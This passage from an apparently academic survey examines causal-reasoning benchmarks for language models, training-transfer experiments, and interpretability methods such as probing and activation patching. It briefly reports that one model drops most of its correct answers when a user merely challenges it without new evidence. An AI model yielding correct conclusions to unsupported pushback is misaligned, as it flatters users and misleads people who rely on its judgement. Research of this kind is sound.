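Difficulty could explain the lower scores on CausalProbe just as well as the freshness of its articles, which Chi and colleagues consider the main cause. Claude 3 Opus scored 13 points lower on e-CARE than on COPA, although both tests were already public when developers trained it. It scored almost seven points lower on the hard version of CausalProbe than on the easy one, although both use the same articles. The ten-point gap between e-CARE and the easy version falls between these two in size, so difficulty could explain it too.

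A second check may even be evidence against CausalProbe's freshness. It measures how improbable the least predictable words in a text are to a model, and the usual assumption is that a low score suggests the model has seen the text before. On one version of the measure, LLaMA 3's score was 7.3 for CausalProbe and 12.2 for COPA. Chi and colleagues read the lower score for CausalProbe as a sign of freshness. The publication dates are better evidence that the articles were new to the models.

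METER is a more careful test of the prediction because it leaves out cause-effect pairs that advanced models could recognise without the passage. Gemini 3 Pro still got 93.5% of METER's discovery questions right. So recent models can identify causes they couldn't have recalled, which counts against the simplest version of the parrot argument. This score doesn't show much causal reasoning, though, since a passage may state the answer outright with a word like "causing".

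### The same structure in new words

Corr2Cause offers a cleaner test of whether wording matters, because its variables are just letters. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) reports that 17 language models did little better than chance on it. Training on Corr2Cause questions raised scores only on similar questions, and the trained models failed when the researchers rephrased the questions or renamed the variables. Renaming a variable can't affect which conclusions follow from a set of correlations, so these models had learned something about the letters and phrases instead of how to draw those conclusions.

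That result is out of date, because the models are from 2023 or earlier. But some recent small and medium-sized models still do badly on the original questions. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 34.5 for Qwen3-32B and 33.3 for Olmo-3.1-32B. These are probably F1 scores, since always answering "no" would give a much higher accuracy.

Dai and colleagues also wrote UNICO, a program that generates 18 types of causal question in three forms. The symbolic form lists variables and probabilities, the code form is a Python function in which an intervention overwrites a variable's value, and the story form is based on a news article or other text. All three use the same kinds of causal structure, but Qwen3-8B correctly answered 35.4% of the symbolic questions, 16.1% of the code questions and 19.8% of the story questions.

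This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the Corr2Cause result, because a story requires the solver to find the probabilities in the text before calculating, whereas renaming a variable adds no work. Qwen3-8B may reason about causes equally well in all three forms but make mistakes when reading the text. Still, its score on symbolic questions overstates how well it would do if someone described a causal problem in ordinary English. The newest model in the study, GPT-5.4-mini, averaged 46.1% across all 18 types.

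### Causal questions with associational answers

Some questions about interventions can be answered without any reasoning about interventions. Suppose the doctors in the original hospital had decided whom to treat by tossing a coin, with severity again recorded beforehand. Of the 500 treated patients, about 250 would be severely ill and 250 mildly ill, so 125 + 225 = 350 would recover, or 70%. Of the untreated patients, 100 + 200 = 300 would recover, or 60%. A solver who has never heard of confounding could subtract one rate from the other and correctly conclude that the treatment raises recovery by ten percentage points.

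Dai and colleagues call such questions "causally naive". Their program finds them by deleting every arrow that leaves the treatment in the causal graph and checking whether the remaining arrows make the treatment and the outcome dependent, given whatever else the question specifies. The treatment and outcome remain dependent in the original hospital, because severity affects both, but not with the coin toss, so the coin-toss question is naive.

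Some counterfactual questions can also be answered without counterfactual reasoning. We might ask what share of severely ill patients would have recovered if doctors had treated them. If we know nothing else about the patients, the answer is the 50% in the table. We need counterfactual reasoning only when we also know something that happened after the treatment decision, for example that a patient received the treatment and recovered.

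When Dai and colleagues let their program generate questions freely, 57.9% of the intervention and counterfactual questions were naive. A model that could do only the lower-level calculation, but did it perfectly, would therefore get more than half of them right. The share was above 70% for seven of the 12 question types. Filtering reduced the overall share of naive questions to 37.9%.

The 57.9% figure applies to UNICO's unfiltered questions, and the share in CLadder or CaLM could be quite different. Each variable in UNICO's graphs has at most two direct causes, which probably makes unconfounded treatments common. But the figure shows that a question can have a correct causal formula and a correct answer key without testing causal reasoning.

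Qwen3-8B got 29.3% of the naive questions right and 17.1% of the others. At those accuracies, reducing the naive share from 57.9% to 37.9% would lower its overall score by only about 2.4 points. The gap doesn't prove that the model relies on the shortcut, since naive questions often need shorter calculations. A model that checks for confounding and finds none will also subtract the two rates, and will get the same answer as a model that skips the check.

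Some questions have the opposite fault and penalise good reasoning. A solver may lose a mark for pointing out that a question lacks necessary information. Human reviewers checked 50 questions from each test and found eight problematic ones in CLadder and four ambiguous ones in CaLM.

### Similar questions with opposite answers

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) pairs questions that have similar wording but opposite answers. In one pair, the first question asks whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season (no), and the second asks whether the monsoon will cause an increase in both (yes). One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set. A model that copies the answer of the most similar training question will therefore get every test question wrong.

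Other pairs prevent a model from learning that the first type of question always has the answer "no". In a pair about typing practice, typing speed and city budget week, practice does cause speed and budget week causes neither, so the two answers are reversed. There are three sets of questions, named after confounders, chains and colliders, with 1,000 test questions in each. The study used only one small model, Llama-3.2-3B:

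| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Written reasoning steps and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning steps gradually left out of training | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

The scores don't really support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that models trained only on answers rely on similar wording. The test is designed so that a model that fully relied on similar wording would score close to 0%, but training on answers left accuracy almost unchanged. The model seems to have learned neither this shortcut nor the causal structure.

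The high scores in the last two rows may not reflect causal reasoning either. In every reversed pair, one of the three events is unrelated to the other two. A solver who notices that city budget week is out of place can work out both answers from the form of the question.

Both models also depended on irrelevant text. When the researchers added the same unrelated sentences before the reasoning steps in training, without changing the causal structures, accuracy fell by an average of 16.1 points for the model trained on full written steps and 9.2 points for the one whose steps were gradually left out.

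### When the tempting answer is wrong

*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) includes cases in which an association makes a false causal claim look plausible. In one case, golfers who use a certain brand of ball get better scores, but they also have more experience and train harder. Only 1,360 of the 5,147 cases belong to the subset in which the associational answer is always wrong. In that subset, GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted the false claim in 17.3% of cases, GPT-4 Turbo in 12.5%, GPT-5.2 in 3.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 1.5%.

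These results suggest that recent models rarely use the simplest associational shortcut. But a model could also get all 1,360 cases in the subset right by another shortcut, rejecting every causal claim. The full benchmark therefore also includes claims backed by good evidence, such as a randomised trial. On a balanced set of 100 cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 96% of the invalid claims but accepted only 40% of the valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected all the invalid claims and accepted 60% of the valid ones, while GPT-5.2 rejected all the invalid claims and accepted 90% of the valid ones. These figures are rough, since the 60% has a standard error of about seven points if half of the cases were valid.

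Models also changed their answers when a user challenged them without giving new evidence. On 304 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 27.3% after the challenge. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 84.5%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 61.8% to 87.2% because it corrected all its wrong answers. A model that relied only on the causal structure would have kept its answers.

Error rates vary so much with the set-up that it is hard to say how often any of these models makes a given mistake. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 15.1% of the false claims in the subset of 1,360. Chang and Geng report a rate of 3.8% with a revised prompt and 1,101 cases. In a different set of 1,000 cases, the same model identified the flaw in the argument 91.2% of the time, but in 49.5% of all cases it identified the flaw and then gave a final answer that ignored it.

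That last result suggests that models get some answers wrong because they fail to use a competence they have. Chang and Geng tested this by asking models to reconsider questions they had got wrong. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31.4% of its mistakes when asked "Are you sure?" and 90.5% when given a critique that named problems such as an unexamined confounder, but this critique also hinted at the right answer. In a later test, another model wrote the critiques without knowing the answer. GPT-4 Turbo then corrected 55.9% of its mistakes, compared with 34.5% when the critiques contained no causal terms.

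So GPT-4 Turbo could apply the idea of confounding to many questions where it had failed to do so unprompted. It is unclear whether GPT-5.2 could do the same. On a larger set of cases, it corrected 69.9% of its mistakes after a causal critique and 74.5% after a critique of the same length without causal terms, so any prompt to reconsider may have been enough.

### Three questions about one passage

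METER asks questions from all three levels about the same passage, so differences between the levels can't come from the passages. Li and colleagues also tested people. These are the percentages of right answers, with no worked examples for the models:

| | Discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
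| Qwen3-4B | 87.0 | 53.5 | 43.3 |

People's scores fell by about five points from discovery to counterfactual questions, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell by about 20. If the higher levels were just harder for everyone, we would expect the two drops to be more similar. Worked examples raised Gemini 3 Pro's counterfactual score to 77.5%, still well below people's.

A shortcut would explain this pattern. A model can answer many discovery questions by finding the sentence that links two events with a causal word. The same method fails on counterfactual questions because no sentence in the passage describes what would have happened if doctors had found the blocked artery earlier. Consistent with this, the share of Qwen3-4B's mistakes that contradicted the passage or the question rose from 6% on discovery questions to 34% on counterfactual ones.

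But some of the drop may occur because models miss relevant information in the passage. When Li and colleagues added the relevant parts of the passage to the prompt as a separate item, scores rose by 3 points on discovery questions, 2.5 on intervention and 4.6 on counterfactuals. The added text only identified which parts of the passage were relevant and contained no new facts or causal rules.

### Counterfactuals without an answer key

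All the tests so far have short answers, which a model can sometimes guess or choose by elimination. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, August 2026) introduced WhatIfBench, a set of 220 questions that require an explanation. One question is what would have happened if people had never widely adopted smartphones. Many answers could be reasonable, so the benchmark assesses how the model gets from the premise to its conclusions.

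GPT-5.4 gives each answer two marks. For the first, it breaks the answer into claims, draws arrows between those the answer presents as cause and effect, and calculates the share of arrows that the text supports. For the second, it checks the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two marks. Among six models, GPT-5.5 scored highest at 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 56.3.

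The most common fault in low-scoring answers was a missing or unsupported step between cause and effect, which appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's low-scoring answers and 70% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Others departed from the premise, in 15% of cases for GPT-5.5 and 30% to 39% for the other models. Reverting to the real world is a natural shortcut for a model trained on far more text about a world with smartphones than about one without them.

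However, 64.6 does not measure how far GPT-5.5 falls short of good causal reasoning, because the study gives no scores for human answers, and an expert might also leave out steps in a long chain of events. The first mark checks whether an answer states its causal links clearly, not whether they are true. The marker also comes from the same developer as the winning model. Its final scores are useful but imperfect. They correlated at 0.83 with those of human markers, who correlated at 0.94 with one another.

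### People use shortcuts too

People also depart from the rules of causal reasoning. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues compared four models with 48 people from an earlier experiment. Both groups read about an effect with two independent causes, a structure called a collider. In one version, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely one of the three was, given information about the others.

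If urbanisation and interest in religion are independent causes of a society's mobility, and we don't know whether its mobility is high, learning that it is highly urbanised doesn't help us predict its interest in religion. But people rated one cause as more likely when the other was present. Psychologists call this an associative bias, because people expect things that belong to the same causal story to occur together. GPT-3.5 showed a stronger bias than people did, but GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't show it.

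Once we know the effect occurred, learning about one cause does change the probability of the other. Suppose each cause is present half the time and either one is enough to produce the effect. Given the effect, the first cause has probability 2/3. If we then learn that the second cause was present, the probability falls to 1/2, because the second cause already explains the effect. If we learn that the second cause was absent, it rises to 1.

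People's ratings followed this pattern too weakly, and the models did no better overall. When the second cause was present, Gemini lowered its rating most clearly, GPT-4o adjusted its rating only slightly, and Claude raised its rating instead of lowering it. When the second cause was absent, Claude raised its rating strongly, GPT-4o did well, and Gemini hardly raised its rating.

Dettki and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model of a collider to each set of ratings, with adjustable strengths for the causes. The ratings correlated with the fitted values at about 0.88 for GPT-4o and Gemini, 0.83 for Claude, 0.77 for people and 0.50 for GPT-3.5. By this standard, three of the four models reasoned more consistently than people did. But people answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have kept their ratings too close to the middle. All four models are now old, so the comparison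 is weak evidence of how current ones would do.

The associative bias fits the definition of a shortcut, since people who show it ignore the causal arrows and treat the variables as merely correlated. Few would conclude that these people can't reason about causes, because they use the causal structure in some judgements and neglect it in others. A language model that makes the same mistake may be doing the same.

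## Tests that change the model: training transfer and internal interventions

Changing a model can reveal more about whether one ability produces all its right answers than correlations between models or lists of their mistakes, neither of which can settle the question. Researchers can take two identical copies of a model, train one on CLadder, and test both on Corr2Cause. The copies have the same size, developer and earlier training, so none of these can explain a difference in their scores.

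### What each account predicts

Suppose two causal tests correlate at 0.5 across models. If a single ability explains this and both tests depend on it equally, training that improves the ability should raise both scores by the same number of standard deviations. In Thomson's theory, each test instead draws on many small skills. If each test uses a random half of the skills, training that improves every skill used by the first test improves only half of those used by the second, so the second test gains half as much. More generally, if the tests use shares p and q of the skills, the second test's gain in standard deviations is √(pq) times the first's, and √(pq) is also the correlation between the tests.

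Real results are rarely this clear. Partial transfer fits both accounts, as well as mutualism, because training also improves things that matter only for the practised test, such as formatting the answer correctly. A complete lack of transfer is also hard to interpret, because training may have improved only how the model reads the practised questions. It is more informative to see which other tests improve and whether transfer is equally strong in both directions.

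### Training on one level of the ladder

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, measured transfer between the three levels of the causal ladder. They wrote a program that generates questions, called RLCausal, which works as follows:

1. Draw a random causal graph with ten variables, each of which is either 0 or 1.
2. Choose random probabilities for each variable given its direct causes, and state the graph and all the probabilities in the question.
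3. Ask for the probabilities of one variable after another is observed (association), after another is set to a value (intervention), or after one is observed and we suppose that another had been set (counterfactual).
4. Calculate the exact answer. A model's answer counts as correct only if its probabilities are within 0.01 of this.

The questions contain no stories, and the solver doesn't have to discover the graph. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters (3B, 7B and 32B) on 8,000 questions from a single level, then tested them on all three. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each question many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. These are the percentages of right answers, leaving out questions where the observation or intervention made no measurable difference:

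| Tested on | Model | Untrained | Trained on association | Trained on intervention | Trained on counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 3B | 7.2 | 26.3 | 24.3 | 20.9 |
| Association | 7B | 18.6 | 57.4 | 39.7 | 40.9 |
| Association | 32B | 58.7 | 78.0 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| Intervention | 3B | 16.5 | 43.8 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| Intervention | 7B | 51.0 | 87.5 | 90.4 | 86.3 |
| Intervention | 32B | 89.4 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 96.4 |
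| Counterfactual | 3B | 3.7 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Counterfactual | 7B | 7.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 | 13.6 |
| Counterfactual | 32B | 11.0 | 18.1 | 16.6 | 16.4 |

Training on one level clearly helped with the others, and transfer was generally more complete in larger models. On intervention questions, the 3B model trained on association scored six points lower than the one trained on interventions. The gap was three points at 7B and zero at 32B.

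Training on interventions raised the 3B model's accuracy from 24% to 90% on intervention questions where only one or two variables matter, but the answers to these can be read straight from the question. On questions with three or four relevant variables, its accuracy fell from 10% to 9%. Lu and colleagues found that after training, the model mostly stated answers without calculating. Its calculations had rarely succeeded before training, so there were few correct ones for the training to reward. Transfer in this model therefore isn't evidence of a shared causal ability.

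### Why association was harder than intervention

Untrained models did better on intervention than on association, which reverses the usual order. Lu and colleagues explain that the levels of the causal ladder normally differ in how much a solver must know about the causes. When a question states the whole causal model, the levels differ only in how hard the calculation is.

The hospital example shows why association can require more work than intervention. The interventional answer, 70%, needs only the share of severe cases among all patients, which the question would state. The associational answer, 58%, needs that share among treated patients, so we must work backwards from treatment to severity: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. Lu and colleagues note that the usual order would return if the intervention questions also included an observation.

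This may explain why transfer at 7B was lopsided. On intervention questions, training on association produced 93% of the gain that training on interventions did. On association questions, training on interventions produced only 54% of the gain that training on association did. Training on association gives practice in nearly everything these intervention questions require, but training on interventions gives no practice in reasoning backwards. Overlapping skills, but not a single ability that improves as a whole, would produce this pattern.

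The counterfactual results also suggest that the shared part is a method of calculation. The standard way to answer a counterfactual question is to build a twin network, which contains one copy of the variables for what happened and another for what would have happened, with the same chance influences on both. Lu and colleagues looked through a sample of the models' answers and found no attempt to build one, even after training, and explaining the method in the prompt didn't help much. Yet training on counterfactual questions raised the 7B model's score on intervention questions from 51.0% to 86.3%. The model had evidently learned something useful from the counterfactual questions without learning counterfactual reasoning, because a simpler calculation works for many of them. This model got 66% of the counterfactual questions right on the full test set, which included questions where the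 observation or intervention made no measurable difference.

### Training on many kinds of causal question

UNICO, the question generator described earlier, covers a wider range of causal reasoning. Dai and colleagues used it to write 66,603 training questions of 18 types, in symbols, code and stories. Three larger models wrote worked answers, and three small models were trained to imitate the correct ones. On new UNICO questions, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 51.2% in Qwen3-4B, from 25.1% to 53.0% in Qwen3-8B, and from 24.4% to 38.2% in Olmo-3-7B, an average gain of 22.9 percentage points.

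Dai and colleagues also tested the models on seven benchmarks from other researchers. There UNICO beat the average of two rival training sets, CauGym and CDCR, by 8.1 points. Against the better rival for each model, the lead averages 5.6 points. The table shows the average change in the three models' scores after each kind of training:

| Benchmark | UNICO | CauGym | CDCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH (everyday causal questions) | +6.3 | +0.1 | −2.1 |
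| Com² (everyday causal questions) | +1.2 | +0.1 | −3.5 |
| CaLM | +9.7 | +5.6 | −7.9 |
| CLadder | +5.7 | +2.0 | +8.7 |
| ExecCF (counterfactuals in code and mathematics) | +16.9 | +1.0 | −19.9 |
| Corr2Cause | +12.6 | +6.7 | +2.8 |
| CounterBench (formal counterfactuals) | +3.7 | −1.4 | +6.9 |

CDCR is made from CLadder questions, so its column shows how training on CLadder questions affects scores on other tests. It raised CLadder scores by 8.7 points but Corr2Cause scores by only 2.8, and most of the Corr2Cause gain came from one model. Scores on CaLM and ExecCF fell sharply. It's hard to see why models would get worse at other causal calculations if the training had improved a general causal ability. But they may have learned habits suited to yes/no questions, which would hide any improvement in reasoning on tests that require a number.

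The Corr2Cause row gives stronger support for a shared formal ability. Training on CauGym raised Corr2Cause scores in all three models, even though CauGym consists of calculation questions like those in CaLM and Corr2Cause involves no arithmetic. UNICO raised them more, perhaps because it includes questions about which variables a graph makes independent. A change in how readily the models call a hypothesis valid could also have contributed. UNICO's gains on everyday questions were smaller, which fits the gap between everyday and formal tests in the correlations. BBEH's causal task has only 200 questions, so even the 6.3-point gain on it is uncertain.

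Dai and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on different sets of 5,000 questions. Training on a single form, such as code, raised accuracy on that form by an average of 20.4 points and on the other two by 7.6. These gains would be similar under the simple one-ability prediction. But training on a mixture of all forms and levels raised accuracy by 23.7 points on average, compared with 19.2 points on the trained form or level when the model trained on only one. The mixture contained fewer questions of each kind, so practice on the other kinds must have helped, unless the last few thousand questions of any one kind add very little.

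Removing questions with shortcuts mattered less than variety. When Dai and colleagues left these naive questions in at their natural rate, accuracy after training was 1.7 points lower.

### From nonsense programs to medicine

In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) tested whether causal training transfers to a new subject. They had GPT-5 write causal models as short Python programs, adding one variable at a time up to ten. The variables had meaningless four-letter names, so knowledge of the world could not help. Running the program with one variable overwritten gives the right answer to an intervention question. The trained language model had to predict the value of every variable, which makes lucky guesses rarer.

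Qwen2.5-3B learned from its own correct solutions, so it could not have picked up general good habits by imitating larger models, as the small models in UNICO may have. Its accuracy rose from 14.7% to 39.2% on new nonsense programs and from 18.3% to 31.1% on programs about medicine, which it never saw in training. So about half of the gain transferred. GPT-5.5 scored 44.7% and 60.9% on the same two tests.

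The improvement also carried over to medical problems described in ordinary language. A model trained on nonsense code did better on these than a model trained on nonsense problems in ordinary language, and training on code first and language second worked best. This is good evidence that some of what the model learned doesn't depend on the form of the question. But what carried over might be skill at following a program step by step, which isn't specifically causal. Training an identical copy of the model only to predict what the programs do when nobody intervenes would help to distinguish this skill from causal reasoning. Astorga and colleagues caution that transfer doesn't guarantee that a model has learned causal mechanisms that hold everywhere.

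### Towers and pyramids

Transfer failed completely in *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that answer questions about pictures. The study used two tasks with coloured blocks. In one, the model judged whether a tower would fall. In the other, it saw a pyramid with one red block and judged whether any other blocks would fall if the red one weren't there. The second question is counterfactual, but answering it also requires judging stability.

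Before training, Qwen2-VL models with 2 and 7 billion parameters did little better than chance. After training on 10,000 pictures from one of the two tasks, the 7B model scored 61% to 91% on the kinds of tower or pyramid it had been trained on, but no model trained on one task did well on the other. A lack of capacity can't explain this, because models trained on 5,000 pictures from each task did well on both.

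There is too little evidence to conclude that judging stability and imagining a block's removal are separate abilities. A model trained on computer-generated towers of two to four blocks was also unreliable on photographs of real towers of the same heights, beating chance only on those with four blocks. It had probably learned visual cues specific to the training pictures, and those cues wouldn't transfer to any other task. The models were also small, and the training adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

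### Causal reasoning or better arithmetic?

Many of these gains could come from skills unrelated to causal reasoning. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), Hu, Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three copies of a small model, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on knowledge-based subjects, with 40,000 problems each. Training on mathematics improved programming and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-based subjects did help with mathematics and programming. Although none of this training was specifically about causal reasoning, similar training on mathematics might also raise CLadder scores.

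The hospital example suggests a way to tell the difference. Suppose a model is asked how many patients would recover if everyone were treated. If it answers 58%, it has used the wrong weights but done the arithmetic correctly. If it writes 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% and gets 75%, it has set up the intervention correctly but miscalculated. Better arithmetic should fix only the second mistake.

Lu and colleagues looked for errors in both reasoning and calculation. They had another model, o4-mini, check samples of 80 worked answers for reasoning errors, such as treating an intervention as an observation or ignoring a dependency. In one sample, training reduced the share of the 7B model's answers with such an error from 40% to 16%. Calculation errors also became rarer. A researcher checked 30 of o4-mini's judgments about reasoning errors and found that 25 were right, so the figures are approximate,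 but they suggest that training improved more than arithmetic.

Better formatting can't explain all of the gain either. Before training, the 7B model got 61.5% of the easiest intervention questions right and 16.1% of the hardest. If every mistake on the easy questions were a formatting error, and such errors were equally common on the hard ones, fixing them would raise the hard score to 16.1/0.615, or about 26%. Training on association questions alone raised it to 52.9%.

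A proper control would use several copies of one model:

- Train one copy on causal questions.
- Train another on questions with the same layout and arithmetic but no causes, such as the average price of two kinds of apple when the question states the weights.
- Train a third on graph questions without causes, such as the puzzle about one-way roads.
- Test all the copies, with a calculator, on causal questions whose answers change if the solver mistakes an observation for an intervention.

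Only the first copy's lead over the other two would be evidence of a gain in causal reasoning. UNICO's comparison with CauGym and CDCR can't provide that evidence, because all three training sets are causal. Dai and colleagues varied the number of decimal places in the probabilities to keep arithmetic from dominating, and Astorga and colleagues avoided continuous variables for a similar reason. These choices make calculation a smaller part of the task, but they don't measure how much of the improvement comes from better calculation.

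UNICO's benefits extended beyond causal questions to medical, legal and table-reading problems. There, it raised by an average of 20.2 points the share of answers whose reasoning stayed consistent with the conclusion and responded properly when researchers altered it. Dai and colleagues attribute this to a causal mindset. But if training taught the models to keep track of their own reasoning, that general habit could have raised their causal scores too.

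### Reading a model's activations

Researchers can also look inside a model instead of retraining it. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small statistical model that predicts something from these numbers. The simplest kind calculates

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where h is the list of activations, and researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit a set of examples. The language model itself stays the same.

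In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) applied probes to CLadder questions whose evidence contradicts common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. Models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters answered only 35% to 53% of 80 such questions correctly. A probe fitted to questions that agree with common sense recovered the right answer from the same models' activations at least 96.9% of the time. Ding and Zhang conclude that a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant causal information.

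The probe may detect something simpler than a solution to the problem, such as the direction of effect stated in the question. It worked almost as well on the smallest model as on the largest, and a model with 0.5 billion parameters is unlikely to solve nearly every CLadder problem internally. Ding and Zhang tested for such surface cues and argue that they can't account for the whole gap.

A model's activations can contain accurate information that doesn't affect its answer. In the hospital's records, someone could guess which patients were severely ill from who got the treatment and be right 80% of the time, but crossing out "treated" in a patient's file wouldn't change the illness. A probe similarly finds an association between activations and answers, so researchers have to intervene on the activations to find out whether the model uses the information.

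### Patching and ablation

The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes two main kinds of intervention on a model's activations. Ablation sets the activations of one part of the model to zero or to their average. Activation patching replaces them with the same part's activations on a different question. If either intervention changes the output, that part contributes to it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) places both methods on the second level of Pearl's ladder, intervention.

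Suppose a model correctly answers that the treatment helps in the original hospital and harms in the second one, where severity develops after treatment. Researchers could run the model on the description of the second hospital, copy the activations from one layer, and insert them while the model processes the description of the original. If the answer switches from "helps" to "harms", those activations carried information that the model uses. Patching one component at a time this way narrows down where the information is.

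Ding and Zhang intervened on the activations of a 7B model in three ways, with different results. First, they removed the direction that best distinguished between paired questions with opposite answers. This shrank the difference between the model's outputs for the two questions by 96%, whereas removing a random direction had almost no effect. Second, they moved the activations along this direction instead of removing it, which hardly changed the answers. Third, they took 42 questions that the model had got wrong and replaced all the activations at the final token with those from a matching common-sense question. The model then answered 57% of the 42 questions correctly.

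The first result suggests that the model uses the direction, though not as a simple switch. But Ding and Zhang intervened in one of the last layers, where activations mostly determine the next word, so they may have removed the difference between "yes" and "no" rather than a causal representation. The third result is also weak evidence, because on yes/no questions, activations copied from an unrelated question could correct about half of the wrong answers by luck. The patch corrected the answers to 57% of 42 questions, which is better than Ding and Zhang's controls with random activations but too close to half to be much evidence about causal reasoning.

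### A bag of heuristics

Arithmetic provides a well-known example of how one apparent ability can turn out to be many small skills. For *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four models, including Llama3-8B, complete prompts like "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. They patched in activations from other sums, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured the effect of each component as

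E = ½ × [(P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r)],

where r is the right answer (158), r′ is the answer to the other sum (38), and P and P* are the model's probabilities before and after patching. If patching lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.02, each fraction equals 1, so E = 1.

The components with large effects form a circuit, a part of the model that accounts for most of its performance on a task. To test the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues ablated everything else and found that the model kept 96% of its performance. They also found that about 200 neurons (the smallest units in a layer) per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the task.

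Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and makes the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond when one of the numbers in the problem falls in a certain range. The model answers 158 because many rules make that number more likely, though no single rule determines it. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind and called the collection a "bag of heuristics". The same kind of mechanism also explained most of the model's arithmetic early in training, so it didn't replace an earlier, more general method.

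This is close to what Thomson imagined. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation are unique to it, but a table of scores wouldn't show this, because a model that adds well probably also subtracts well. The other 55% also matter for at least one other operation, so arithmetic isn't completely fragmented. The finding is about models that answer immediately. A reasoning model that writes out the subtraction digit by digit could combine the same small rules into a general procedure.

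Later studies of other tasks have found less piecemeal mechanisms. In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), models read long sequences that moved between neighbouring points on a graph, then predicted the next point. Patching in activations from a sequence based on another graph made that graph's connections more likely, even ones the model hadn't seen in the sequence it was reading. A store of observed steps couldn't produce this effect, so the activations must represent something about the graph as a whole. The graphs weren't causal, but Corr2Cause and CLadder also require keeping track of a graph.

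A model can also use more than one method for the same type of question. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) examined two-step problems, such as finding the chief executive of the company that makes a product. The company was clearly detectable in the model's intermediate activations for some products but not for others, where the model seemed to go directly from product to executive. Patching generally had larger effects when the company was detectable, which suggests that the difference is real. A model might likewise work through a causal graph to answer a question about an unfamiliar drug but recall the answer to one about smoking and cancer.

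### Do causal tasks share components?

No one appears to have published a test of whether different causal tasks rely on the same components of a model. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) comes closest in method. It identifies which attention heads (components that move information between tokens) contribute to mathematical, commonsense and grammatical tasks in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. "Causal" in its title refers to the interventions on the model, and the tasks don't test causal reasoning as such.

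A similar study of causal tasks could start by finding the components that matter for confounding questions in CLadder. Researchers would then ablate them and test the model on Corr2Cause, COPA and counterfactual stories, with the road puzzle and plain arithmetic as controls. If a single causal mechanism exists, scores on the causal tests should fall together while scores on the controls stay about the same. If scores fall as much on the road puzzle as on Corr2Cause, the components probably handle graphs of any kind. Finding one set of components that matters only for interventions and another that matters only for counterfactuals would be strong evidence of separate skills.

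Overlap in components would prove little by itself, because every yes/no test needs components that produce the word "yes". Researchers could learn more by patching, which here means copying activations from the hospital problem in symbols into the same problem told as a story about fields and fertiliser. Severity or poor soil would come before the treatment in one version and after it in the other. If the model's conclusion about the fertiliser changed to match the order of events in the hospital, the model would be using a representation of causal structure that works in both.

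Researchers would need to repeat the experiment on several models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used patching to find where models plan the rhyme in a couplet. Gemma-3-27B relied on the last word of the first line in its earlier layers and on the line break after about layer 30. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word had an effect, but patching the line break did not. Models that write equally good couplets can differ in where they store the plan, and the same could be true of causal reasoning.

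## From a causal test score to safe behaviour in new situations

Developers can't test a language model in every situation it will meet. A model that advises a hospital may have to deal with a drug that didn't exist when its developers tested it. If causal reasoning is one capability, scores on causal tests might show how the model will cope. The argument has four premises:

1. To act safely in new conditions, a model has to predict the effects of its actions.
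2. Predicting those effects requires causal competence.
3. Causal tests measure this competence.
4. The competence is unified enough for success on tested tasks to predict success on untested ones.

Even if all four premises are true, they only make causal competence necessary for safety, not sufficient. A low score would therefore be a reason not to trust a model in new conditions, but a model with a high score could still behave unsafely because it has bad goals.

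### Does safe action require causal knowledge?

Some systems can be safe without predicting much. A program that passes every unfamiliar case to a doctor only has to detect which cases are unfamiliar. But this is safe only when a doctor is available and waiting does no harm.

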